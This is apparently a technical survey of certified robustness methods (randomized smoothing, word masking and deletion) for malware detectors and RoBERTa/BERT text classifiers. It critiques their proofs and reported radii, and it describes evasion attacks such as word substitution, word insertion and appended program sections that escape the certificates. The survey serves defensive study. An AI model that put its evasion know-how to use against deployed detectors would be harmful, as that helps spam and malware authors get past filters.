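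Noise protects a feature because a noisy value of 5.2 could have come from either 5.00 or 5.10, whereas an exact value distinguishes the two. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) derives a valid certificate for noise added to only a random subset of an input's parts. The noisy versions of the original and altered inputs overlap only when that subset includes every altered part, so all other votes have to count as lost.

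By this reasoning, the scheme for malware tables cannot certify robustness to any change in even one feature. An altered feature appears with its exact value in 72% of the variants, and a worst-case base classifier could switch its answer on all of them, overturning even a unanimous vote. The milder setting is worse, because the exact value appears in 81% of the variants.

Three changes would each give a valid certificate:

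- The defender could add noise to all 2,381 features before hiding any groups. The formula would then hold as written, because hiding groups afterwards only discards information and cannot help the attacker.
- The defender could add noise to most features and use the certificate of Scholten and colleagues, which limits both the number of altered features and the total distance. With noise on a random 90% of the features and none hidden, it could cover at most six altered features, since the chance that all of them receive noise falls below one half at seven.
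- The defender could drop the noise and hide far more groups. If 10 of 48 groups remain visible, the overlap argument certifies any change to two whole groups when the true vote share is 90%. With 38 groups visible, as in the paper, it certifies none.

All three leave the base classifier with less to work from, so the 99.81% would probably not survive unchanged.

The paper also describes a search for the largest noise level at which p stays above one half, and treats this level as giving the maximum radius. But Φ⁻¹(0.5) is zero, so the radius is close to zero when p is only just above one half. The radius is largest at a noise level where p is still clearly above one half.

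### One added section, measured in features

If the defender repairs the certificate and a program has a valid radius of 0.3, the number of bytes the attacker may change depends first on the features' units. EMBER measures file length in bytes, and the paper describes no rescaling. Without rescaling, appending a single byte moves the feature table by at least 1, more than three times the radius.

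The defender can therefore rescale each feature by its typical spread. This example uses only three features: file length (spread 1,000,000 bytes), number of sections (spread 4) and share of zero bytes (spread 0.1). The program has 102,400 bytes and five sections, and 20% of its bytes are zeros. The table gives the distance for five edits.

| Edit to the file | Change in length | Change in sections | Change in share of zeros | Distance |
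|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a section of 512 bytes, 10% zeros | +512 | +1 | −0.0005 | 0.25 |
| Add a section of 25,600 bytes, 10% zeros | +25,600 | +1 | −0.02 | 0.32 |
| Append 25,600 bytes, 10% zeros | +25,600 | 0 | −0.02 | 0.20 |
| Append 25,600 bytes, 20% zeros | +25,600 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Overwrite 2,048 zeros in slack space | 0 | 0 | −0.02 | 0.20 |

Making the section fifty times as large raises the distance only from 0.25 to 0.32, because most of the distance comes from the section count. Overwriting 2,048 bytes moves the features about as far as appending 25,600. The radius of 0.3 covers about 300,000 appended bytes if they have the same proportion of zeros as the file, but it does not cover the 25,600-byte section. The radius therefore does not correspond to any single number of bytes, and a different choice of spreads would change every distance in the last column.

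The real table adds more changes to each row. A new section has a name, a size and an entropy, the header records a new total size, and the shares of the other 255 byte values change along with the share of zeros. Some features also change greatly after tiny edits. The header has a four-byte field for the program's build time, and changing it usually does not affect how the program runs. EMBER stores this time as a number of seconds, so editing those four bytes can change its value in the table by billions.

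The paper uses cosine similarity to measure how far PyMetaEngine moves the table, and the similarity was above 99% for most rewritten files. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers, not the distance between them, and depends mostly on the largest numbers. For example, doubling every feature changes the distance but leaves the similarity at 100%. Cosine similarity therefore cannot show that a rewritten program lies within a radius of 0.3, so the paper's claim that the label is safe whatever PyMetaEngine does to the file is unsupported.

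### Tables without files, and files outside the radius

A radius in feature space also covers feature tables that no program could produce, such as one with 5.1 sections. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) explains that, for most feature mappings, different files can share a table and some tables belong to no file. An attacker who computes the ideal change to a table still has to find a program that produces the changed table. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) adds that valid edits have side effects on other features, and argues that defenders should therefore assess the threat on actual files.

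Such a file is hard to find, but that gives a defender little protection. In early experiments on Android malware, *PAD* (2023) found that side effects did not notably weaken the attacks. The impossible tables don't invalidate a certificate, but the classifier gives up accuracy to stay stable on them. The main danger is easy edits that move the features outside the certified radius.

CertRob, which Gao and Yan published in 2024, smooths the features of PDF files and is meant to account for this gap. According to *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, it restricts the smoothing with constraints on the features and prioritizes features using Shapley values, which divide a prediction's score among the features that contributed to it. Its threat model includes edits to real PDF files as well as direct changes to features. Such constraints could keep the defender from protecting against impossible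 tables, but they do not by themselves limit how many features a real edit can change. That summary omits the type of noise and the measure of distance, and the strength of the guarantee depends on both.

PDFs show why such a limit matters. A PDF is a tree of objects such as pages, fonts and scripts, and an attacker can copy in a whole branch from a harmless document. If the detector has one feature for each path in the tree, the new branch switches on the features for all its paths at once. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) breaks known attacks down into basic operations on the tree, such as inserting or deleting a branch, and trains the classifier until a verifier can prove that its label withstands them. The guarantee therefore counts operations on the file rather than changed features. It covers only a stated number of operations, and an attacker can perform more, though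 the paper found that this training also made evasion harder for attackers who ignore the limits.

### When a feature certificate limits a real attacker

To turn a valid radius into a guarantee against an attacker, the defender must prove how far each permitted edit can move the table. With the 256 byte shares, overwriting one byte of an n-byte file lowers one share by 1/n and raises another by 1/n, a distance of √2/n. Overwriting m bytes moves the shares by at most √2 · m/n, wherever the bytes are. If a detector used only these shares and had a valid radius of 0.001, a 250,000-byte program would be certified against up to 176 overwritten bytes. Random deletion at a 99.5% rate covers at most 138. Whether a detector could stay accurate under that much noise is untested here, and the average share is only about 0.004.

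The bound fails if the detector also uses the build time or any other field that the attacker can set freely. The defender then has to drop the field, cap its value, or hide it often enough for the overlap argument to apply.

An attacker who can add unlimited sections can exceed any certified radius, so large payloads need a different kind of guarantee. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* replaces the radius with a list of transformations that the attacker can apply any number of times. The defender chooses features that these transformations cannot decrease, such as the number of sections or imported functions, and trains a classifier whose malicious score never falls when a feature rises. Adding any number of sections therefore cannot turn a malicious verdict into a harmless one.

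Byte shares do not qualify, because adding other content lowers them, as in the example above. The paper lists only 40 features, compared with EMBER's 2,381. The paper also assumes that the attacker lacks the malware's source code. An attacker with the source code can remove imported functions, which lowers a feature that must never decrease for the proof to hold.

An attacker might also swap one Windows function for an equivalent one, which lowers one count and raises another. A combined count of both functions would not change. The paper's ERDALT framework learns such combinations from examples of attacks. Its designers claim only empirical robustness, since an attacker may use a transformation missing from the examples.

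## Masking or deleting words in text classifiers

A text classifier takes a sequence as input, as MalConv does, so the certificates for raw bytes also apply to text, with words in place of bytes. But texts are much shorter than programs. At the 99.5% deletion rate that RS-Del uses on programs, a 38-word news summary would usually lose every word. Defences for text therefore hide between half and 95% of the words, and their certificates cover changes to a few words. A single word can also determine the correct label, which is rarely true of a single byte.

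### Masking a fixed share of the words

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, adapted Levine and Feizi's ablation to text and called the method RanMASK. The defender replaces a fixed share of the words, for example 90%, with a placeholder and takes the vote as before. The base classifier is RoBERTa, a language model already trained to fill in words hidden by the same placeholder. Zeng and colleagues then train it further on masked texts. The certificate holds for up to a certain number of replaced words, whatever the attacker replaces them with, including synonyms, misspellings and unrelated words.

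The proof is the overlap argument with one refinement. As before, Δ is the share of versions in which at least one altered word is visible. The overlap argument assumes that the winning label loses all of these votes, but some of them may have gone to another label already. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract only βΔ, where β is the share of those versions that voted for the winning label on the original text. The label is safe if its vote share p satisfies

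p − βΔ > 1/2.

This inequality is correct, but β depends on which words the attacker alters. RanMASK estimates β by averaging over random choices of words, finds that the average is close to p, and uses p in place of β, even though an attacker does not choose words at random.

A small example shows that the resulting certificate can be false. A ten-word film review has four positive words, and each version shows two of the ten. The base classifier outputs "positive" whenever at least one of the four is visible, which happens in 30 of the 45 possible versions, or 66.7%. One altered word is visible in 20% of the versions, so RanMASK calculates the loss as 0.667 × 0.2 = 0.133. That leaves 53.3%, and the review gets a certificate for one replaced word. The attacker then replaces one of the four positive words with a harsh one, and the base classifier outputs "negative" whenever the harsh word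 is visible. Only 21 of the 45 versions are still classified as positive, so the label changes. The ordinary overlap argument subtracts the full 0.2, which leaves 46.7%, so the review correctly gets no certificate.

The estimate matters most when the vote is divided. For a text of 38 words with four visible, the overlap argument needs 87% of the votes to certify robustness to four replaced words, while RanMASK needs 80%.

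### Radii that are one word too large

RanMASK is best known for its median certified radii of five words on AG News, a set of short news items on four topics, and two words on SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews. Both radii are one word too high, because the published procedure raises the number of altered words until the certification condition fails and then returns that number instead of the last one that passed.

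The paper's own results show the error. At a masking rate of 40%, they give a median radius of one word on AG News. At that rate, one altered word is visible in about 60% of the versions, so it could overturn even a unanimous vote. The correct medians are four words and one word. When Huang and colleagues ran RanMASK on AG News for comparison with their own method, they also got a median of four words at masking rates of 90% and 95%.

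*MaskPure* (2024), a later masking defence, estimates its radii in a similar way and appears to make the same error. It reports a median radius of one word at a masking rate of 10%, at which an altered word stays visible in nine out of ten masked versions. It compares these radii with RanMASK's but acknowledges that the comparison is not entirely fair.

RanMASK's accuracy on AG News fell from 96.2% at a masking rate of 40% to 91.1% at 90%. On SST2, it fell from 92.4% at a masking rate of 30% to 81.4% at 80%, and at 90% the model failed to learn the task.

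Zeng and colleagues explain the method's practical strength by observing that an attack usually needs all of its altered words to work, and that masking nearly always hides some of them. *RobustMask* (2025) repeats this reasoning for models that rank texts. The certificate depends on every altered word being hidden, which happens less often. If five words in a 38-word text are altered and masking leaves four words visible, no masked version shows all five altered words, but 45% show at least one. The classifier may therefore resist many attacks that its certificate does not cover.

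### Deleting words, with more than two labels

CERT-ED, a method for text by Huang and colleagues, deletes each word with probability p_del and joins the remaining words, as RS-Del does with bytes. RS-Del was designed for two labels, so the winning label always had at least half the votes. In a news classifier with four topics, the winning label may have only 45% of the votes.

CERT-ED handles this by bounding the strongest rival as well. Suppose the attacker substitutes r words. By the common-subsequence argument, the winning label loses at most 1 − p_del^r of the vote, and any rival gains at most the same amount. The lead therefore shrinks by at most 2(1 − p_del^r). If μ is the winner's share and μ′ the runner-up's, the certified radius is

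r = log(1 − (μ − μ′)/2) / log p_del, rounded down.

With two labels this is the RS-Del formula. With four labels and a deletion rate of 90%, a label with 45% of the votes gets a radius of one word if the runner-up has 20%, even though 45% is not a majority. The defender uses sampling to estimate a lower bound on μ and an upper bound on μ′. As in RS-Del, substitutions are the worst case, so the same radius covers insertions and deletions.

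### One added word

Consider the ten-word spam message "You have won a cash prize, call this number today". The defender makes versions of it with seven words hidden in each, and the classifier labels 90% of them as spam.

If the attacker replaces one word, both methods keep the label. Under masking, the new word is visible in 30% of the versions, and at least 60% of the versions are still classified as spam. Deletion gives the same bound.

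If the attacker puts "Hello" in front, the message has eleven words, so its Hamming distance from the original is undefined and the masking certificate does not apply. Padding both messages to the same length would not help, because the shift would count as eleven changed positions.

Deletion removes "Hello" in 70% of the versions. Those versions have the same distribution as the shortened versions of the original message, 90% of which are classified as spam. At least 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of all versions are therefore classified as spam, which is still a majority, so the label does not change.

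An attacker can get outside what the masking certificate covers without typing a new word, because a space inside "number" turns one word into two. Under deletion, this counts as two edits, one substitution and one insertion. Published attacks do add words. In one test message, an attack called Clare fooled an undefended spam filter by inserting two words, and CERT-ED had certified that message against three edits.

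### Results on five datasets

Huang and colleagues compared CERT-ED with RanMASK on the same RoBERTa model, using the sample sizes and error rate from the RS-Del experiments. The table shows both methods at a 90% deletion or masking rate, where deletion can certify at most six edits. The LUN and SatNews datasets contain unreliable and satirical news.

| Dataset | Average words | Undefended accuracy | Masking: accuracy | Masking: median radius | Deletion: accuracy | Deletion: median radius |
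|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 38 | 94.8% | 92.4% | 4 | 91.7% | 3 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 | 93.5% | 86.9% | 2 | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam-assassin (email) | 228 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 6 | 97.8% | 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 99.2% | 97.9% | 6 | 98.3% | 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 4 | 93.2% | 5 |

A deletion radius of six covers every change that a masking radius of six covers, and also all insertions and deletions up to six. Deletion therefore gives the stronger certificate on the four datasets with longer texts, where it is also more accurate.

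Huang and colleagues measure the advantage by the number of altered texts that each certificate covers, and report a factor of up to 10^10 on SatNews. This amounts to only one or two extra edits, because one more edit in a text of 385 words, with a vocabulary of about 50,000, multiplies the number of possible texts by several million.

Masking did better than deletion on AG News, the dataset with the shortest texts. Masking preserves the length of the text and the position of each visible word, which Huang and colleagues suggest helps when few words remain. In long texts, however, hundreds of placeholders may confuse the model. Because deletion shortens the input, certifying an IMDB review took 3.3 seconds, compared with 13.3 seconds for masking.

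Raising the deletion rate to 99% shows how much each task depends on single words. The average Spam-assassin email then keeps two or three words, yet accuracy was 84.2% and the median radius was 25 words. Accuracy dropped to 68.0% on IMDB and to 25.1% on AG News, about what guessing among four topics would give.

### Attacks on the smoothed text classifiers

Huang and colleagues also attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset with five published attacks. TextFooler and BERT-Attack replace words, DeepWordBug misspells them, and Clare and BAE-I can also insert new words. The table gives some of the results, as the percentage of texts that each classifier still labelled correctly after the attack.

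| Dataset and attack | Undefended | Masking | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, TextFooler | 22.1 | 48.5 | 56.1 |
| AG News, Clare | 29.5 | 77.3 | 67.9 |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 8.0 | 53.0 | 54.0 |
| IMDB, BAE-I | 28.1 | 81.9 | 71.1 |
| Spam-assassin, TextFooler | 36.2 | 93.9 | 95.5 |
| SatNews, TextFooler | 50.7 | 80.7 | 83.5 |

Deletion did better than masking against word replacement and misspelling on all five datasets. It did worse on three datasets against the two attacks that insert words, even though only deletion has a certificate for insertions.

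The time limit probably explains part of this. Each attack had ten minutes per text, and an attack that ran out of time counted as a failure. Because the deletion classifier answers faster, attackers could query it more often. On AG News, Clare made 8,891 queries on average against the deletion classifier and 4,253 against the masking one. On SatNews, every Clare attack on either smoothed classifier timed out, so the high accuracy there is weak evidence of robustness.

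The vote also makes these attacks harder. They change one word at a time and keep the change that lowers the classifier's score most, but one small change often leaves the vote the same. Zeng and colleagues tested this effect by averaging the base classifier's scores instead of counting votes. On AG News, RanMASK's accuracy under TextFooler was 42.7% with averaging and 55.1% with voting. Under BERT-Attack it was 30.0% with averaging and 41.1% with voting, while the undefended model got 26.7%. Much of the measured robustness may therefore come from the vote hiding information that a better search might recover. RS-Del's vote blocked gradient attacks in a similar way until its designers worked around it. The certificates do not depend on how well an attack searches.

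Some defences use masking only for this kind of practical robustness. For their attack tests on SST2, Zeng and colleagues masked 30% of the words. An altered word then stays visible in 70% of the masked versions, so nothing can be certified. They also tried masking words to which a language model assigned low probability in context, since an attacker probably put them there. This raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 12.9% to 23.4%, but the overlap formula no longer applies when the choice of masked words depends on the text. RSMI, from *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023), also masks words for empirical robustness.

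### Allowing only listed synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) lets the attacker replace every word in the text, but only with synonyms from a list that the defender also has. Two words count as synonyms if the vectors that represent their meanings are similar enough.

To make each version of the text, the defender replaces every word with a random one from its neighbourhood, a set of up to 100 related words, instead of hiding any words. If the neighbourhoods of "good" and "excellent" share 95 of their 100 words, replacing one with the other can affect at most 5% of the votes. Three such replacements can affect at most 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, of the votes. The label is safe if its lead over the runner-up is more than twice that figure.

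SAFER builds each word's neighbourhood by following chains of synonyms. If a chain links no more than 100 words, they all have the same neighbourhood, so exchanging one for another does not change the distribution of randomized versions of the text. A certificate can therefore cover changes to every word at once.

On IMDB, SAFER certified 87.35% of reviews with BERT, a language model similar to RoBERTa, against replacement of any or all words. An existing synonym attack had cut an undefended BERT's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%. With a simpler network, certified accuracy rose from 65.6% for neighbourhoods of 20 words to 81.2% for 100, then fell to 65.1% for 1,000 because random swapping garbled the reviews too much.

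The guarantee covers only substitutions on the synonym list. Zeng and colleagues object that a defender cannot control which synonyms an attacker uses. TextFooler may consider up to 50 for one word, BERT-Attack generates them during the attack, and synonym lists don't include misspellings. RanMASK's guarantee covers all of these changes, but only when they affect a few words per text.

### The dispute over Text-CRS

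In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) claim certificates for replacing words with synonyms and for reordering, inserting and deleting words. They report an average certified accuracy of 90.2% with the best setting for each operation, dataset and model, but give no radius for that figure. Huang and colleagues left Text-CRS out of their experiments because they calculated that it covers zero edits for almost any text.

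Text-CRS works on the list of word vectors inside the model, which has a fixed length n and is padded with blanks. Deleting a word turns its vector into a blank and moves that blank to the end, so the later words move up. To protect against both changes, the defender shuffles all the words at random and blanks out a random share of them. For insertions, the defender shuffles the words and adds Gaussian noise to the vectors. The theorem's guarantee covers edits that stay within two limits, one on the total number of places that words move and one on the change to the vectors.

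Huang and colleagues argue that the first limit is too small to certify even one edit. The limit equals n times the winner's lead, so it can never exceed n. Deleting the first word of a text that fills all n places moves n − 1 words by one place each and the blank by n − 1 places, a total of 2(n − 1). For 40 words the total is 78, almost twice the maximum of 40. The same problem occurs for any text longer than two words, and for an insertion at the front. A certificate for one edit must hold wherever the edit falls, so the edit-distance radius is zero.

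The arithmetic is right, but it applies to the worst case. Deleting the 30th of 40 words moves words by a total of only 20 places, which a classifier with a large lead can tolerate. The calculation also assumes that the text has no padding. If the model accepts 256 words and the text has 40, deleting the first word still moves words by a total of 78 places, but the maximum rises to 256. Text-CRS can therefore certify a deletion anywhere in a text that is short compared with the model's input.

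The objection also applies more to the stated limit than to the method behind it. After a full random shuffle, the distribution of versions doesn't depend on the original word order, so reordering the words doesn't change the votes and the limit on movement is unnecessary. Deleting a word then has the same effect as blanking it, which the defender already does in a share p of the versions, so RS-Del's argument for deleted bytes applies directly. With p = 0.7 and 90% of the votes, the label keeps at least (0.9 − 0.3) / 0.7 = 85.7% after one deletion. With two labels, it survives four deletions. The deletion scheme in *Text-CRS* supports this bound, although the paper's theorem does not give it.

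The insertion certificate has a second problem that shuffling does not solve. The noise allows only a small distance between the inserted word's vector and the vector it displaces. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a BERT model with a typical radius withstands about 53% of insertions drawn from the five words nearest in meaning, and about 11% of those drawn from the nearest 50. An attacker who can insert any word will choose one beyond that distance, so Huang and colleagues are right about insertion. Text-CRS's own deletion scheme would do better, because a word added to spare padding is deleted in a share p of the versions, so the label keeps at least 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of the votes.

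A classifier that shuffles its input cannot distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". In the experiments, losing word order had little effect on accuracy. With every IMDB review fully shuffled, the BERT model reached 91.8% certified accuracy against reordering, compared with 91.5% accuracy for the undefended model on reviews in their normal order.

### When one word changes the meaning

Changing one word in a one-line review, from "loves" to "hates", reverses the correct label. A classifier that labels both versions correctly therefore has a certified radius of zero on each. A larger radius would mean that it gives both versions the same label and so gets one wrong.

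Zeng and colleagues define an adversarial example as one that keeps the meaning of the original. Their certificate cannot check this, so it covers the switch to "hates" along with the harmless synonyms. Certified accuracy does not reveal this problem, because a test set of ordinary reviews seldom includes the same review with its verdict reversed. Zeng and colleagues also note that if "love" is the only positive word in a text, a masking rate above 50% removes it from most versions, and the vote then depends on neutral words. Sentiment classifiers therefore lose the most accuracy from smoothing. At a deletion rate of 90%, accuracy fell by 5.2 percentage points on IMDB and by 0.2 on Spam-assassin.

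Attack results are ambiguous in the same way. Zhang and colleagues used a 2023 version of ChatGPT to check texts that had fooled a classifier, and it rated 73% of them as having much the same meaning as the originals. For some of the rest, the classifier may have been right to change its answer, although a language model of that period is not a reliable judge.

SAFER certifies only word substitutions that preserve meaning, which it takes from a list of synonyms. Its guarantee therefore depends on the quality of the list. Words with opposite meanings often appear in the same contexts and get similar vectors, so Ye and colleagues had to adjust the vectors to keep antonyms apart. The certificate also doesn't cover any change that the list omits.

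Huang and colleagues respond by choosing other tasks. Whether an email is spam or an article is satire usually depends on the whole text, and spammers have a reason to attack a classifier that most film reviewers lack. On Spam-assassin, with a deletion rate of 95%, accuracy was 97.8% and the median radius was ten words. Changing ten words of a 228-word email will rarely turn spam into legitimate mail.

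However, the label may survive far more than ten edits, and an attacker may also make far more than ten. A spammer can add a paragraph of ordinary prose, just as a malware author can add sections from harmless programs. At a deletion rate of 95%, the certificate covers at most 13 words, whatever the length of the text. That is a third of an average AG News item but about 3% of an average SatNews article.

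## Deletion rates that depend on the length of the input

At a deletion rate of 90%, a 50-word restaurant review shrinks to about five words and a 600-word review to about 60. Five words may be too few to classify the review, while 60 are probably more than the classifier needs. The extra words don't raise the ceiling on the certified radius, which is six words for both reviews.

In the CERT-ED experiments, which used one deletion rate for a whole dataset, the suitable rate also differed between long and short texts. On SatNews, with 385 words per article, raising the rate from 90% to 95% increased the median radius from five words to eight and lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. On AG News, with 38 words per item, the best of the three rates tested was 80%.

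### Keeping about the same number of words

In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues let the deletion rate rise with the number of words n:

rate = max(p_lb, 1 − k/n),

where k is the number of words to keep on average and p_lb is a minimum rate. If k is 100 and the minimum is 50%, the rate is 50% for a 200-word text and 90% for a 1,000-word text, and both keep about 100 words.

In the experiments, k is the number of words that a text of average length keeps at the minimum deletion rate. For IMDB film reviews, which average 231 words, a minimum of 90% gives k = 23. The table compares this setting with a fixed rate of 90%. The ceilings assume a unanimous vote.

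| Words in the review | AdaptDel rate | Words kept, AdaptDel | Ceiling, AdaptDel | Words kept, fixed rate | Ceiling, fixed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 231 | 90% | 23 | 6 | 23 | 6 |
| 500 | 95.4% | 23 | 14 | 50 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 23 | 29 | 100 | 6 |

AdaptDel raises the deletion rate for texts longer than average, and their ceiling becomes about 0.69 × n/k, which here is 3% of the text. For shorter texts, the minimum deletion rate applies and nothing changes. Without the minimum, the 100-word review would have a deletion rate of 77% and a ceiling of two words, and much shorter reviews would get no certificate. Huang and colleagues chose the minimum to avoid this and accept that it may reduce accuracy.

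### Why the fixed-rate proof no longer works

The fixed-rate proof works because, for every remnant that the original and altered texts share, an edit changes the probability by the same factor. Under AdaptDel, inserting a word lengthens the text and so raises the deletion rate for every other word. This makes short remnants relatively more likely and long ones less likely, so the factor is no longer the same for all of them.

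For the four-word message "Claim your free prize", setting k to 2 gives a deletion rate of 50%, so all 16 possible remnants are equally likely. If the base classifier labels all of them spam except the empty remnant and "Claim" alone, the vote for spam is 14/16, or 87.5%.

The attacker now puts "Hello" in front, so the message has five words and the deletion rate rises to 60%. The two remnants that the classifier gets wrong are both short, so their combined probability among the remnants without "Hello" rises from 12.5% to 21.6%. If the classifier also labels every remnant with "Hello" harmless, the spam share is 0.6 × 0.784 = 47.0%, and the label changes. The fixed-rate formula would still certify the label at the new rate, because it keeps the old 87.5% and gives a guaranteed share of 0.6 × 0.875 = 52.5%.

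### The worst case as a knapsack problem

The defender knows how many votes the label won but has not checked every remnant, so the bound has to assume the worst distribution of those votes. Suppose the original has n words and rate p, the altered text has n′ words and rate p′, and their longest common subsequence has m words. A shared remnant of i words has the probability

- w_i = (1 − p)^i · p^(n − i) in the original, for each way of choosing its words, and
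- v_i = (1 − p′)^i · p′^(n′ − i) in the altered text.

Let μ be the label's share of the vote on the original. As in the fixed-rate proof, the label must have won shared remnants with total probability at least W = μ − 1 + p^(n − m). In the worst case, these are the remnants whose w_i add up to at least W and whose v_i add up to as little as possible. Finding them is a knapsack problem in which each remnant has weight w_i and value v_i.

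It is easy to solve because all remnants with the same number of words have the same weight and value, and the ratio v_i/w_i rises or falls steadily with i. The defender sorts the remnants by length and takes the ones with the lowest ratio until their weights reach W. If the text has grown, the longest remnants come first, so the dissenting votes fall on the shortest, as in the example. If it has shrunk, the order reverses. (The published formula scales the weights and values by 1/p^(n − m) but does not scale W. This can make the bound lower than necessary but never too high.)

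A second knapsack problem gives an upper bound on the runner-up's share. It maximises the value instead and counts every remnant that contains a new word as a vote for the runner-up.

Both bounds depend only on the vote shares and the three lengths, so the defender can check each combination of insertion, deletion and substitution counts instead of every possible altered text. Ten edits give 66 combinations. The search starts at a radius of zero and increases it one edit at a time until some combination lets the runner-up catch up. Huang and colleagues report that these calculations take less than 5% of the certification time.

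The printed pseudocode for this search returns the first radius that fails instead of the last one that passes. The experiments apparently used a correct version. The median radius on IMDB was zero at a minimum deletion rate of 50%, but the printed pseudocode would have returned a radius of at least one for almost every correct prediction.

The change in rate matters little for long texts. If a 1,000-word text keeps 23 words on average and its label wins 95% of the votes, the label still has at least about 75% after ten insertions and 74% after ten substitutions. Substitutions do not change the length, so the fixed-rate formula still holds for them with the text's own deletion rate.

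### Tuning the rate for each group of lengths

AdaptDel+ replaces the single k with a separate value for each group of lengths. The number of groups ranged from 4 for SpamAssassin to 17 for Yelp. For each group, Huang and colleagues took up to 200 training texts and searched for the k that gave the largest radius at which at least 75% of the texts (40% for Yelp) were classified correctly and certified. They trained the base classifier on texts with random deletion rates between 70% and 99% and didn't retrain it after the search. Tuning took 8 to 12 hours per dataset on one graphics card.

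The rate still depends only on length, so the same proof covers AdaptDel+. But k, the average number of words kept, can jump between neighbouring length groups. Suppose texts of up to 229 words keep 10 words on average, and texts of 230 words or more keep 20. Inserting one word into a 229-word email then doubles the typical length of its remnants. Even if the predicted class gets 99% of the votes, the other 1% could all come from remnants of 18 words or more. Such remnants are rare before the insertion but make up most of the vote after it, so the email would get no certificate. Huang and colleagues mention that the tuned values do not always rise with length, and suggest smoothing them.

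### Results on four text datasets

Huang and colleagues compared both methods with CERT-ED and RanMASK at a 90% deletion or masking rate. They used the same base model and sample sizes as in the CERT-ED experiments. The Yelp task is to predict a review's rating from one to five stars, and even the undefended model classified only 69.3% of reviews correctly. A misclassified text counts as zero in the mean radius.

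| Dataset | Accuracy, CERT-ED | Accuracy, AdaptDel | Accuracy, AdaptDel+ | Mean radius, CERT-ED | Mean radius, AdaptDel | Mean radius, AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 58.6% | 57.0% | 56.2% | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| IMDB | 88.3% | 88.0% | 88.1% | 2.35 | 2.86 | 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 97.8% | 97.7% | 96.9% | 5.03 | 6.25 | 12.35 |
| LUN | 98.2% | 97.9% | 95.1% | 4.94 | 5.65 | 10.69 |

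The paper reports that the adaptive methods raise the mean radius by over 50% on average and lower clean accuracy by 0 to 2%. The 50% figure combines both methods. Compared with CERT-ED, AdaptDel raises the mean radius by 23% on average and AdaptDel+ by 71%, with almost all of the gain on SpamAssassin and LUN. AdaptDel+ also lowers clean accuracy by more than the reported 2% on Yelp (2.4 percentage points) and LUN (3.1).

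The gains come mainly from long texts. On Yelp and IMDB, results improved clearly for the longest quarter of texts and were mixed for shorter ones. A few very long reviews raise the average length, so most reviews are shorter than average, and AdaptDel treats them the same way a fixed deletion rate would. On LUN, AdaptDel+ did worse than the other methods on the shortest quarter, which Huang and colleagues attribute to unstable tuning.

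A higher fixed deletion rate achieves much of AdaptDel+'s gain on SpamAssassin. CERT-ED with a fixed rate of 95% had 97.8% accuracy and a median radius of ten words. AdaptDel with a 95% minimum had 97.7% accuracy and a mean radius of 11.6 words, close to the 12.35 of AdaptDel+. The comparison at 90% therefore reflects both a higher overall rate and a rate that varies with length.

Deleting a larger share of each long text also saves time. Certifying an IMDB review took 1.8 seconds with AdaptDel+, 2.9 with AdaptDel and 3.3 with CERT-ED. However, AdaptDel was no more robust than CERT-ED against five published attacks. For example, TextFooler reduced AdaptDel's accuracy on IMDB from 86.0% to 48.5% and CERT-ED's from 88.0% to 53.0%, with 200 reviews tested for each.

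### Counting the texts inside a certificate

The paper's main result is an improvement of "up to 30 orders of magnitude" in the size of the certified region, measured as the number of altered texts it contains. Huang and colleagues had already used this measure to compare CERT-ED with RanMASK.

The count grows extremely fast with the radius. In a 228-word email, the average length in SpamAssassin, there are about 2 × 10^11 ways to choose six words. With a vocabulary of 50,265 words, each chosen word has 50,264 possible replacements. For substitutions alone, that gives:

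| Words replaced | Different texts |
|---|---|
| 6 | 3 × 10^39 |
| 7 | 5 × 10^45 |
| 11 | 9 × 10^69 |
| 12 | 8 × 10^75 |

Letting an attacker replace 11 words instead of six multiplies the number of possible texts by about 10^30. Similarly, on SpamAssassin, the median size of the certified region rose from about 10^39 texts with CERT-ED to 10^73 with AdaptDel+, while the mean radius rose from five words to 12. Plain AdaptDel raised the mean radius by a quarter but left the median size almost unchanged.

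Nearly all the counted texts replace words with random ones, so no attacker would send them. The total also depends on the assumed vocabulary of 50,265 words, which is the number of word pieces that RoBERTa recognises. The certificate, however, treats anything between two spaces as one word, and an attacker can type any string there. With ten times as many words, the same five extra edits would add 35 orders of magnitude instead of 30. The measure is useful for comparing two certificates on the same text, but the radius is a better guide to what an attacker must do.

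The same caution applies to program files. Huang and colleagues point out that, for RS-Del, a radius of 128 bytes around a 10 KB file covers more than 10^606 files. But there are about 10^24,000 files of that length, and an attacker who appends 129 bytes is outside the certificate.

### What a length-dependent rate might do for program files

Program files vary far more in length than film reviews, so AdaptDel seems well suited to them, but the paper reports no experiments on program files. The figures below are unpublished estimates based on the RS-Del results.

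At a 99.5% deletion rate, a typical Sleipnir2 program of 250,000 bytes keeps about 1,250 bytes. If that is enough for a program of any length, the deletion rate could increase with length from a minimum of 99.5%. The ceiling on the certified radius would stay at 138 bytes for programs of up to 250,000 bytes, then rise to 554 bytes at 1,000,000 bytes and to a little over 1,100 at 2 MB, where RS-Del cuts files off. Even this eightfold gain for the largest files would leave the ceiling far below the median of 34,700 bytes that the Slack attack changed.

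The assumption may also be too generous. On VTFeed, the typical file was about twice as long and kept roughly 5,500 bytes at a 99% deletion rate, but accuracy was only 86.9%. If a detector needs 5,500 bytes, the ceiling for a 2 MB file is about 250 bytes. RS-Del's results do not break down accuracy by file length, so we cannot tell from them how many bytes a detector needs from a large program.

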